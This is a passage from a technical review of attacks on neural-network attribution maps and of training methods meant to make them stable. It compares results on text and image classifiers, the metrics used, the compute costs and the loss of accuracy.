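
| Text | Correlation with original map | Similarity to original text | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "press the delete key" | 1 | 1 | – |
| "hit the delete key" (TEA) | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |
| "newspaper the delete key" (TEF) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 |

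A measure based only on the maps would also rank TEA's change as more damaging, but it would not reflect that TEF's smaller effect required a nonsensical sentence. The ratio accounts for both the change in the map and the change in the text, but its denominator can be close to zero. For "hit", the rounded similarity of 0.98 gives $0.525/0.02\approx26$, while unrounded values of 0.976 or 0.984 would give 22 or 33. Averages of $k$ may therefore depend heavily on a few pairs of nearly identical texts.

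Ivankay and colleagues also tried a denominator based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. They tested up to 16 combinations of classifier and attribution method on each of the same five datasets. For most combinations, TEA found values of $k$ that were 30% to 50% higher than TEF's with sentence similarity, and 50% to 150% higher with perplexity. These values are probably underestimates, because the published pseudocode keeps the word that changes the map most, regardless of its effect on the denominator.

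### DARE: training against word substitutions

Neither of these papers changes the training, but *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) does. It adapts the attributional training that they had earlier used for images, with a similar attack as the inner step. They tested it on medical text, where general synonym lists lack much of the vocabulary, so DARE (short for DomainAdaptiveAREstimator) takes its candidate replacement words from a language model suited to each dataset. On cancer research abstracts, a model trained on biomedical papers had the hidden word among its top five predictions 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the general model that TEA uses.

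One training step works as follows.

1. Rank the words by the gradient of the distance between the original map and the map of a slightly noisy copy. The noise serves the same purpose as the random start in image training.
2. For each of the top words, ask the language model for five candidates and compute a new attribution map for each.
3. Keep the candidate that raises the training objective most, and continue until 5% of the words have changed.
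4. Update the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the classification loss on the altered text and the cosine distance between the two IG maps.

The search tries real words and computes their maps directly, so it avoids long chains of gradient steps through the input. It still takes a lot of computation, since changing six words with five candidates each requires at least 30 IG maps for one training text.

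Ivankay and colleagues call the resulting networks FAR-IG. They compared them with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which replaces words to raise the classification loss. The three datasets were:

- Hallmarks of Cancer, with 1,852 research abstracts and ten possible labels, using BioLinkBERT.
- Drug Reviews, with 215,063 patient reviews sorted into five ratings, using RoBERTa.
- MIMIC-III, with 59,647 hospital discharge summaries and the 50 most common diagnosis codes, using Clinical-Longformer, a transformer for long documents.

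In the first and third datasets, a text can have several labels. There, the attack must leave the whole set of predicted labels unchanged. The map is the sum of the maps for each predicted label, so evidence for one label can cancel evidence against another.

The tests covered input gradients, IG, attention weights and DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activations with those for a reference input. The table gives the results for IG, the method used in training. The constant $r$ is the same kind of ratio as $k$, but it uses cosine similarity to compare the maps and a similarity model trained on medical sentences to compare the texts.

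| Dataset | Training | Cosine similarity of maps | Similarity of texts | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer | Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| | Adversarial | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| | FAR-IG | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Drug Reviews | Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.92 | 3.3 |
| | Adversarial | 0.49 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| | FAR-IG | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| MIMIC-III | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.82 | 2.8 |
| | Adversarial | 0.00 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

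FAR-IG made the maps much more stable on both datasets where it has results. The evidence for adversarial training is weaker. On MIMIC-III it lowered $r$ by 11%, but the attacked maps were as unrelated to the originals as they were without it. $r$ fell only because the attack happened to choose words that changed the text slightly more, which increased the denominator. The results on Drug Reviews were similar. Since $r$ alone doesn't show this, the two parts of the ratio need to appear separately, as they do in DARE.

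There are no FAR-IG results for MIMIC-III, whose discharge summaries average 2,500 words. Ivankay and colleagues don't explain why, but they describe FAR training as a bottleneck without large graphics processors, because it has to store the computations of several passes through the network.

The effect is visible in a single text, a review of the antidepressant Zoloft that includes the words "i didn't feel much better or happier and it made me feel really drowsy".

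| Training | Substitution found by the attack | Cosine similarity of maps | Similarity of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "happier" → "anything" | −0.32 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | "happier" → "stronger" | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| FAR-IG | "sexual dysfunction" → "nerve dysfunction" | 0.79 | 0.93 |

All three networks remained fully confident in the same rating. But in the ordinary network, words that had counted towards the rating now counted against it, and vice versa. Ivankay and colleagues show the scores of individual words only as colours.

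### How far to trust the gains

The FAR-IG networks had an advantage in these tests because their training used the same search, language model, budget and number of candidates as the test attack. Adversarial training used a different attack. Ivankay and colleagues did not test a stronger attack, and they warn that one might succeed. FAR-IG also attacked 60% of the texts in each training batch, compared with 30% for adversarial training. Its batches were one eighth the size, so its weights received eight times as many updates over the same number of epochs. Some of FAR-IG's lead may come from these differences.

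For Drug Reviews, the paper labels this version AAT, which searches for changes in the map alone, but its settings list a weight of zero for the map term in the search. By the printed formula, the search would use only the classification loss. Either the number is a mistake or the search didn't work as described.

A more basic problem is that the substitutions can reverse the meaning of a text. A masked language model suggests words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. In one drug review, the attack changed "another failed med" to "another miracle med", along with two other words, and the similarity model still gave the pair a score of 1.0. In another, the patient wrote that other drugs had made them more anxious, and the attack changed this to say that they never had, with a similarity of 0.97. A reader would expect the word scores to change in such cases.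 Training the network to keep them the same could make it less responsive to differences that matter, while its measured stability would improve.

FAR-IG also made the cancer classifier less accurate. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, fell from 0.82 to 0.73, mainly because the classifier assigned more false labels. On Drug Reviews, accuracy rose from 90% to 92%.

An earlier study raises further doubts about adversarial training. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked the IG maps of a BERT classifier trained on TextFooler's altered texts, and those of ordinarily trained DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers. With up to 10% of the words changed, Spearman's correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.53 for the adversarially trained BERT on film reviews, compared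 with 0.65 for DistilBERT and 0.64 for RoBERTa. On news articles it was 0.38, compared with 0.81 and 0.73. Ivankay and colleagues cite this study as evidence that adversarial training stabilizes attributions, but its figures don't support that. The figures don't prove the opposite either, because Sinha and colleagues didn't test an ordinarily trained BERT.

### Training without a search over maps

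Other methods avoid computing a map for every candidate word. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, give each word in the vocabulary a learned importance $\phi$ between 0 and 1, which is the same in every text. They collect altered texts that fool the classifier's predictions, train on these and the originals, and add the penalty

$$\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}|,$$

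where $x_i$ is an original word, $x'_i$ its replacement and $\gamma$ the weight of the penalty. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.4, the pair adds $0.5\gamma$ to the loss. They repeat the attack and the training three to five times. The penalty needs no second derivatives, and Chen and Ji report more consistent explanations and predictions for four kinds of classifier, including BERT. But a fixed score per word can't reflect context: "great" deserves a different score in "great acting" than in "a great disappointment".

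In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) train a substitute for a network's attention weights that must lead to nearly the same predictions as the original weights and share most of their top $k$ words. The inner step uses projected gradient descent to perturb the weights directly, which is possible because they are continuous, and training then limits how much the prediction changes. This protects the prediction from changes in the map, whereas the usual aim is to protect the map from changes in the text. A network that ignored its attention weights would satisfy this limit perfectly, but its attention map would explain nothing. Hu and colleagues separately tested word substitutions and report more stable attention with almost no loss of accuracy.

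Perturbing the embeddings would be closest to the image methods. Gradient ascent works on embeddings without modification, but the resulting point usually corresponds to no real word. Chen and Ji describe earlier defences that add noise to embeddings or search among mixtures of them, but these train only the predictions, not the attributions.

These three training methods date from 2022 and 2023, and the evidence for them comes only from small classifiers. The two FAR-IG networks have 108 and 125 million parameters and process at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. None of the three papers reports training a model that generates text, which would need a separate map for every word it produces.

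## How far the reported gains depend on the baseline, the network and the metric

Figures from different papers often aren't comparable, even though most of the image experiments described so far use the same attack and the same two measures. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, Chen and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both applied PGD adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 and seven inner iterations of size 2/255. Both then ran the top-k form of IFIA against the IG maps for 50 iterations. Chen and colleagues measured a top-100 intersection of 68.85%, and Singh and colleagues measured 86.13%. This 17-point difference is larger than most of the gains that new attribution losses have shown over PGD training.

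### The same method on two networks

Chen and colleagues used a small residual network with five blocks of 16 to 64 filters. Singh and colleagues used WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the standard width. With ordinary training, the large network scored 68.74%, almost the same as the small one scored with adversarial training. The training schedules also differed. Chen and colleagues ran each attack three times and kept the most damaging result, which Singh and colleagues don't mention doing. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but together they are about as large as the effect of adversarial training.

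Singh and colleagues copied IG-NORM's score of 74.81% from the original experiments on the small network. In their table, this score is 17 points below ART and 11 below plain PGD training, although IG-NORM beat PGD training in the original experiments. It is fairer to compare each method with the PGD baseline on its own network.

| Experiments on GTSRB | Ordinary | PGD | Attribution loss | Lead over PGD |
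|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, small network | 54.16% | 68.85% | 74.81% (IG-NORM) | 5.96 points |
| Singh and colleagues, large network | 68.74% | 86.13% | 91.96% (ART) | 5.83 points |

ART and IG-NORM lead their PGD baselines by practically the same amount. ART's lead is arguably the stronger result, because gains are harder to make near 100%. ART recovered 42% of the top pixels that PGD training had lost, while IG-NORM recovered 19%. But on Flower, IG-NORM led its PGD baseline by 9 points, and ART trailed its own by 1. Singh and colleagues claim a margin of about 6 to 18% over earlier work on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On GTSRB, only the lower figure comes from a comparison with a matched baseline.

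Wang and Kong later trained both methods under the same set-up. IG-NORM had the higher top-k intersection on all three of their datasets, by 4 to 20 points, and ART scored higher only in Kendall's tau on CIFAR-10. These results remove the case for a 17-point advantage for ART, but they don't prove that IG-NORM is better, since ART may need settings that Wang and Kong didn't use.

### How much adversarial training achieves alone

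Comparing gains within each set of experiments is more informative than comparing raw scores. The last column below shows the gain in top-k intersection over ordinary training from PGD training without an attribution loss, as a share of the best method's gain. If ordinary training scores 50%, PGD training 65% and the best attribution loss 70%, the share is 15/20, or 75%.

| Dataset | Experiments | $k$ | Ordinary | PGD | Best attribution loss | PGD's share of the gain |
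|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Chen and colleagues | 100 | 46.61% | 62.56% | 72.45% | 62% |
| MNIST | Ivankay and colleagues | 50 | 43% | 52% | 77% | 26% |
| MNIST | Wang and Kong | 100 | 32.21% | 34.35% | 56.13% | 9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Chen and colleagues | 100 | 39.01% | 46.12% | 72.08% | 21% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ivankay and colleagues | 50 | 43% | 71% | 81% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wang and Kong | 100 | 42.83% | 32.00% | 80.62% | None |
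| SVHN | Singh and colleagues | 100 | 60.43% | 39.67% | 61.37% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Singh and colleagues | 100 | 40.25% | 69.00% | 92.90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and Kong | 1,000 | 46.71% | 72.21% | 80.26% | 76% |
| GTSRB | Chen and colleagues | 100 | 54.16% | 68.85% | 74.81% | 71% |
| GTSRB | Singh and colleagues | 100 | 68.74% | 86.13% | 91.96% | 75% |
| Flower | Chen and colleagues | 1,000 | 8.12% | 55.87% | 66.33% | 82% |
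| Flower | Singh and colleagues | 1,000 | 38.22% | 80.84% | 79.84% | All |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ivankay and colleagues | 300 | 8% | 81% | 92% | 87% |

The two groups now agree on GTSRB, where PGD training achieves 71% and 75% of the gain. It also achieves more than half of the gain, and usually more than three quarters, on the other colour datasets except SVHN. These shares are, if anything, too low, because the comparison uses the best of several attribution losses, chosen after the results were known. Results on the two greyscale datasets are inconsistent. PGD training made Fashion-MNIST maps 28 points more stable in one set of experiments and 11 points less stable in another.

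The choice of $k$ also affects the raw scores, because chance agreement is about $k/n$ for maps with $n$ values. For the top 100 of 1,024 pixels on GTSRB, that is 10%. Wang and Kong use the top 1,000 on CIFAR-10, which only makes sense if each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Each map then has 3,072 values, and chance agreement is 33%. Their ordinary network's 46.71% is therefore much closer to chance than the 40.25% that Singh and colleagues measured with a $k$ of 100.

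There were theoretical reasons to expect adversarial training alone to help. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shares three of its five authors with IG-NORM. According to the summary in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023), the 2020 paper proves that adversarial training with a per-pixel budget leads to IG maps that are stable in 1-norm, and shows in experiments that the maps become sparser. As with IG-NORM, stability in 1-norm doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

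### The instability that remains

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* re-examines adversarial training with newer measures. It compares a network with ordinary training, one with PGD training, and one with PGD training plus the smoothing block mentioned earlier. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps after the first layer or residual block, recombines the channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. All three networks were tested on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation budget in PGD training was 0.1 on the first two datasets, about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but only 1/255 on ImageNette.

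The paper's theory covers a one-layer network $f(x)=H(w^\top x)$, for which the input gradient $\phi$ satisfies

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Low curvature and small weights therefore limit how far the map can move. But the ranking by absolute score can't change at all in a one-layer network, as noted under IG-NORM, so the theorem is only suggestive about deep networks.

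Sparsity rose as expected. The Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a single pixel has nearly all the importance, went from 0.49 to 0.68 for CIFAR-10 gradient maps. On ImageNette, with its small budget, it went only from 0.51 to 0.53. Although the maps were also more stable under Gaussian noise, adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on relative output stability (ROS):

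$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Here $z$ is the vector of class scores, the division by $\phi(x)$ is done pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The value is high when the map changes a lot but the scores change little, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Map | Ordinary | PGD | PGD with smoothing |
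|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | IG | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Input gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | IG | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

PGD training raised ROS in all six cases, by 1% to 27%. Smoothing then reduced it, but never to the level of ordinary training. However, a second table in the paper gives the ROS of the smoothed CIFAR-10 network's IG maps as 4.16 instead of 4.36, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The lower figure would be below that of ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, smoothing with a median filter instead of a Gaussian one gave the best ROS for gradient maps and the worst for IG maps.

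The apparent loss of stability may come partly from the formula for ROS. Adversarial training makes a network's output scores change less, which shrinks the denominator. It also produces sparse maps with many attribution scores near zero, which inflate the numerator. If a pixel's attribution score rises from 0.100 to 0.110, it contributes a relative change of 0.1, but the same increase from 0.001 contributes a relative change of 10. Both effects would raise ROS even if the visible part of the map changed no more than before. Separate figures for the numerator and denominator would show whether these effects explain part of the loss.

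ROS addresses a gap in the usual test, which requires only that the predicted class stay the same. An attack can keep the class but change its score a lot, and by completeness the IG map must then change too. Some of PGD training's advantage in top-k intersection may therefore come from steadier scores. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) addresses the same problem in evaluating attribution methods, with a measure intended to distinguish wrong maps from accurate maps of a poorly trained network.

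The 65 graduate students who rated gradient maps in the same 2026 study clearly preferred those from adversarial training. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with PGD training and 3.14 with smoothing added. PGD training accounted for nearly all of the increase. The study included no attribution attack and no network trained with an attribution loss, so it can't show whether such a loss would add anything.

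### Pixels that move by one or two places

Kamath and colleagues (AAAI 2024) blame much of the apparent fragility on the top-k intersection metric itself. If the most important pixels form a thin vertical line and a perturbation moves the line one pixel to the right, the top-k intersection is zero, even though a person would see the same map.

Their locality-sensitive measures, called LENS, count near misses. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels before the perturbation and $T$ the top $k$ after it, and let $N_w(S)$ be all the pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. Then

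$$\text{LENS-precision} = \frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}.$$

With $w=0$, both are the ordinary top-k intersection. With $w=1$, a pixel counts as preserved if a match lies anywhere in the 3-by-3 square around it, so the shifted line scores 100%. For rank correlations, they first replace each score with the average over its square.

The choice of metric has a large effect on the scores. For ordinarily trained networks under the top-k attack, top-k intersection was close to 40% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while LENS-precision with $w=1$ was above 90%. On one Flower photograph, top-1000 intersection was 14% and LENS-recall with $w=2$ was 40%. Kamath and colleagues then also chose the top 1,000 pixels so that none lies in another's square, which spreads the selection over more of the picture, and LENS-recall rose to 95%.

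These increases need a comparison with chance, which the paper doesn't give. The chance level of LENS-recall is the share of the image that the squares around $S$ cover. If the top pixels were scattered at random, then, ignoring the edges of the image, the levels would be:

| Images | $k$ | Square | Top-k intersection by chance | LENS by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 by 28 | 100 | 3 by 3 | 13% | 71% |
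| Flower, 128 by 128 | 1,000 | 5 by 5 | 6% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 1,000 | 7 by 7 | 2% | 63% |

Real maps are less scattered, so their squares overlap and the true chance levels are lower, which is how the Flower photograph could score 40%. But forcing the selected pixels apart removes much of the overlap and pushes the chance level above 79%, so most of the jump to 95% is not evidence that the map is stable. A wide enough square will make any map look stable, and Kamath and colleagues also prove that the corresponding distance between two maps never increases as $w$ grows.

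The attack is another weak point. The top-k attack is designed to push pixels out of the top $k$ and gains nothing by moving the importance far away, so a measure that tolerates short moves will show little damage. Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to target LENS-precision, but the new version was weaker by both measures. They conclude that attacking a locality-sensitive measure is difficult and may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a good attack of this kind, high LENS scores show only that an attack designed for a different measure did little damage. The targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues can replace a map with an unrelated picture, so fragility isn't limited to small shifts.

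Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare the maps of Flower images before and after a perturbation, and report that 70.37% of answers agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k intersection. They counted an answer for top-k only if the participant preferred the original map. They counted it for LENS if the participant thought the maps were the same, thought they differed but both suited the image, or preferred the perturbed map. Someone who found the two maps dissimilar could therefore count as agreeing with a measure that rated them similar. The survey may also have been very small, since the percentages match 19 and 8 answers out of 27, although a multiple of 27 could give the same percentages.

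The choice of metric can change which training method looks best. On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with a PGD-trained one after randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by a fixed amount.

| Map | Measure | Ordinary | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Top-k intersection | 26.38% | 19.47% |
| IG | LENS-recall, $w=3$ | 71.48% | 73.35% |
| Input gradient | Top-k intersection | 38.25% | 17.25% |
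| Input gradient | LENS-recall, $w=3$ | 78.75% | 72.45% |

For IG, adversarial training is 7 points worse on top-k intersection and 2 points better on LENS. For the input gradient, it is worse on both metrics. A 2-point difference means little unless we know how much of the image each network's squares cover, so the reversal for IG is weak evidence for adversarial training.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarially trained networks disappears on larger datasets, but their table supports this only for random noise. When Ivankay and colleagues ran an actual attack on Restricted ImageNet, PGD training raised top-300 intersection from 8% to 81%. The two studies used different datasets, networks and values of $k$, but a gain that large makes it unlikely that larger images alone stop adversarial training from helping against attackers. On the four small datasets that Chen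 and colleagues had used, Kamath and colleagues found that PGD training and IG-SUM-NORM gave more stable maps than ordinary training by both the old and the new measures.

Tolerating small shifts still makes sense for a user who looks at a heat map as a picture, but the argument doesn't extend to text or tables of personal data, where neighbouring features can mean entirely different things.

### Limits of the test protocol

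Chen and colleagues compute stability only over correctly classified images, so a less accurate network's average leaves out more of the difficult ones. This has little effect on their results. On Flower, the ordinary network classified 118 of the 136 test images correctly and IG-SUM-NORM classified 112. Even if IG-SUM-NORM's average had included six more images, all scoring zero, it would have fallen only from 66% to 63%. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* avoids the problem by using 1,000 images that all three networks classify correctly. Neither approach measures stability on misclassified images, although a developer looking for faults would want to examine the maps for those images.

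IFIA also gives different results from run to run, because parallel computation on graphics processors isn't fully deterministic. Chen and colleagues therefore ran it three times per image. They kept the run with the lowest Kendall's tau, so the top-k intersection they report isn't necessarily the lowest that the attack found. On MNIST, the attack targeted the top 200 pixels, but the score counted only the top 100. The attacks also run for a fixed number of iterations, usually 50 or 100, whether or not they have stopped making progress.

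Small test sets limit precision. If top-k intersection varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 115 Flower images has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.6 points. On that assumption, ART's 1-point deficit on Flower is indistinguishable from zero, but IG-SUM-NORM's 10-point lead over PGD training is probably real. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test images. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty, and most of the published comparisons use a single run.

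Two papers can use the same name for different quantities. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's rank correlation as the proportion of feature pairs that have the same order in both maps. Without ties, that proportion is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.50 would appear as 0.75. Anyone who compared such a figure with those of Chen and colleagues would mistake the difference in definition for a large improvement.

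All these measures reward stability alone, and *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) points out that a meaningless constant explanation would be perfectly stable. Few of the defences have been tested against an attack designed specifically for them. A good score against IFIA also does not rule out a worse perturbation that the search missed. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) makes this objection to IG-NORM, ART, the correlation loss and IGR, arguing that none of them guarantees protection of the map against every perturbation within the budget that leaves the prediction unchanged.

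## What the training costs in compute and accuracy

An ordinary training update computes one gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Training for stable attribution maps usually requires many more per update, and it often lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Counting gradients

On GTSRB, PGD adversarial training with seven inner iterations computes eight gradients per update, one for each iteration and one for the weights. IG-NORM also runs seven inner iterations, but each one approximates an IG map using input gradients at five points on the path. The outer step uses 50 points, for a total of 7 × 5 + 50 = 85 input gradients per update. Training has to differentiate each of these again because the map is built from gradients.

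The table applies the same count to all four of Chen and colleagues' datasets. These are counts from the published settings, not measured times, and they leave out the gradient of IG-NORM's classification loss.

| Dataset | PGD training | IG-NORM, inner step | IG-NORM, outer step | IG-NORM, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 41 | 40 × 10 = 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 50 | 250 |
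| GTSRB and Flower | 8 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 50 | 85 |

IG-NORM needs 11 to 12 times as many gradients as PGD training, before counting the second differentiation. On MNIST, both methods ran for 100,000 updates, compared with 25,000 for ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues report that the inner search took most of the training time, which is why they used so few points there. With 50 points in both steps, an update on GTSRB would need 400 input gradients instead of 85. The search is also harder to speed up with more hardware, because each iteration needs the result of the one before. The 50 gradients along a path don't depend on one another, so a large enough machine could compute them all at once.

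The outer step may not need 50 points. On MNIST, a network trained with 10 points kept 67% of its top 100 pixels under attack, compared with 63% for PGD training. On GTSRB, the same change would cut the count from 85 to 45. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of points on their other datasets and found that 50 usually worked well, but they published the scores only for MNIST.

ART takes much less compute because it has no path integral and needs only two input gradients for each evaluation of its attribution loss. Singh and colleagues use three inner iterations and one outer step, so they compute eight input gradients per update. PGD training on GTSRB also computes eight, but ART has to differentiate each of its gradients again.

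### Running times

That second differentiation adds a lot of training time. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that penalizing a single input gradient made training take about four times as long, so computing and differentiating that gradient took about as long as three ordinary updates. ART, which uses eight gradients, took 26 times as long to train in Joo and colleagues' test, so each gradient again added the time of about three ordinary updates.

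At the same rate, IG-NORM's 85 gradients would make an update on GTSRB about 250 times slower than an ordinary one. A run that takes one hour with ordinary training would take about eight hours with PGD training, a day with ART and more than ten days with IG-NORM. The IG-NORM figure is a rough extrapolation, because parallel computation could shorten the outer step.

Methods without an inner search are faster. Training with Joo and colleagues' combined loss took four to five times as long as ordinary training. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* describes its curvature penalty as needing little computation because it also avoids an inner search. But computing that penalty directly requires the input gradient of every class score, which means 10 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

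*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* reports a 37% improvement in robustness with 16% more training time per epoch on a ResNet-50. The baseline is probably another method that already trains on perturbed images, because even the simplest attack adds one gradient computation per update, which would roughly double the time of ordinary training.

### Accuracy on clean images

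The next table shows natural accuracy in the two sets of experiments. CUB-200 is the dataset of bird photographs.

| Experiments | Dataset | Ordinary | PGD | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 99.17% | 98.40% | 98.74% | 98.34% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 90.86% | 85.73% | 85.13% | 85.44% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | GTSRB | 98.57% | 97.59% | 97.02% | 95.68% | – |
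| Chen and colleagues | Flower | 86.76% | 83.82% | 85.29% | 82.35% | – |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.26% | 87.32% | – | – | 89.84% |
| Singh and colleagues | SVHN | 95.66% | 92.84% | – | – | 95.47% |
| Singh and colleagues | GTSRB | 99.43% | 98.36% | – | – | 98.47% |
| Singh and colleagues | Flower | 93.91% | 92.64% | – | – | 93.21% |
| Singh and colleagues | CUB-200 (ResNet-50) | 81.12% | 70.30% | – | – | 77.51% |

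IG-SUM-NORM is adversarial training with an added penalty, and on the greyscale datasets the adversarial part accounts for more than 90% of the lost accuracy. On GTSRB it accounts for only a third of the loss. IG-SUM-NORM lowered accuracy there by 2.9 points, which tripled the error rate from 1.4% to 4.3%. The 4.4-point loss on Flower is larger but much less certain, because it amounts to six of the 136 test images.

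ART lost less accuracy than PGD training on all five datasets. This is probably because its inner step searches for perturbations that damage the map, and inputs perturbed this way are easier to classify correctly than inputs perturbed to cause errors. When Singh and colleagues changed the search to target the prediction as well, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.84% to 85.33%, lower than with PGD training.

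The difference was largest on CUB-200, where the network has to tell 200 species apart. PGD training lost almost 11 points of accuracy there, even with a quarter of the usual budget, while ART lost fewer than 4. With a VGG network, though, ART was 1.6 points more accurate than ordinary training.

### How the weight trades accuracy for stability

Training minimizes $L+\lambda R$, where $L$ is the average classification loss and $R$ is the average attribution loss. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much $L$ can rise for a given fall in $R$ without increasing the total. With $\lambda=0.5$, a fall of 0.1 in $R$ offsets a rise of up to 0.05 in $L$.

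A larger weight can only move the best solution towards stability. Suppose training finds the exact minimum for two weights $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$, with losses $(L_1,R_1)$ and $(L_2,R_2)$. Each solution is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

$$L_1+\lambda_1R_1\le L_2+\lambda_1R_2, \qquad L_2+\lambda_2R_2\le L_1+\lambda_2R_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(R_2-R_1)\le 0$, so $R_2$ can't exceed $R_1$. The left-hand inequality then implies that $L_2$ is at least $L_1$.

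The classification loss can rise without accuracy falling. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss for that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the prediction is still right. A small weight can therefore improve stability somewhat while barely reducing accuracy. Once stability has levelled off, as it did for ART at a weight of about 0.75, increasing the weight further risks lowering accuracy for little added stability.

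Chen and colleagues chose the weight based on stability alone. For IG-SUM-NORM, they used a weight of 1 on GTSRB and 0.1 on the other three datasets. The method also lost the most accuracy relative to PGD training on GTSRB, as one would expect with a weight ten times as large.

Another possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. For most of the training on GTSRB, Chen and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for both attribution losses, at most a tenth of the rate for the ordinary network. The number of updates was the same, so the networks trained with attribution losses may simply have learned less.

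The theoretical trade-off also assumes that training finds the true minimum. Chen and colleagues' ten MNIST runs varied widely in stability, though all had a natural accuracy between 98.5% and 98.8%.

### A high learning rate instead of a penalty

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the learning rate affects how stable the maps are. In May 2026 they compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on Imagenette. Their own method, which they call implicit curvature regularization, adds nothing to the loss and uses a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable.

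Their sensitivity measure is the distance between the maps from before and after an attack, with each map scaled to length 1. If the angle between the maps is $\alpha$, this distance is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, so 0 means no change in direction and 2 means a complete reversal. The attack's objective also subtracts a very small penalty for changing the network's output.

The table gives results for input-gradient maps and includes the reported spreads for ResNet-50. "Passes" counts forward and backward passes per update. Sharpness-aware minimization optimizes for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

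| Training | Passes | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 2 | 75 ± 5% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation added after training | 2 | 10 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Explicit penalty | 3 | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 74% | 0.08 |
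| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 4 | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 4 | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 2 | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 73% | 0.07 |

On ResNet-50, the high learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, or from an angle of about 36° to about 6°. The explicit penalty did about as well but took four times as long. It needs only one more pass than ordinary training, but one of its passes differentiates a gradient, which takes more compute than an ordinary pass.

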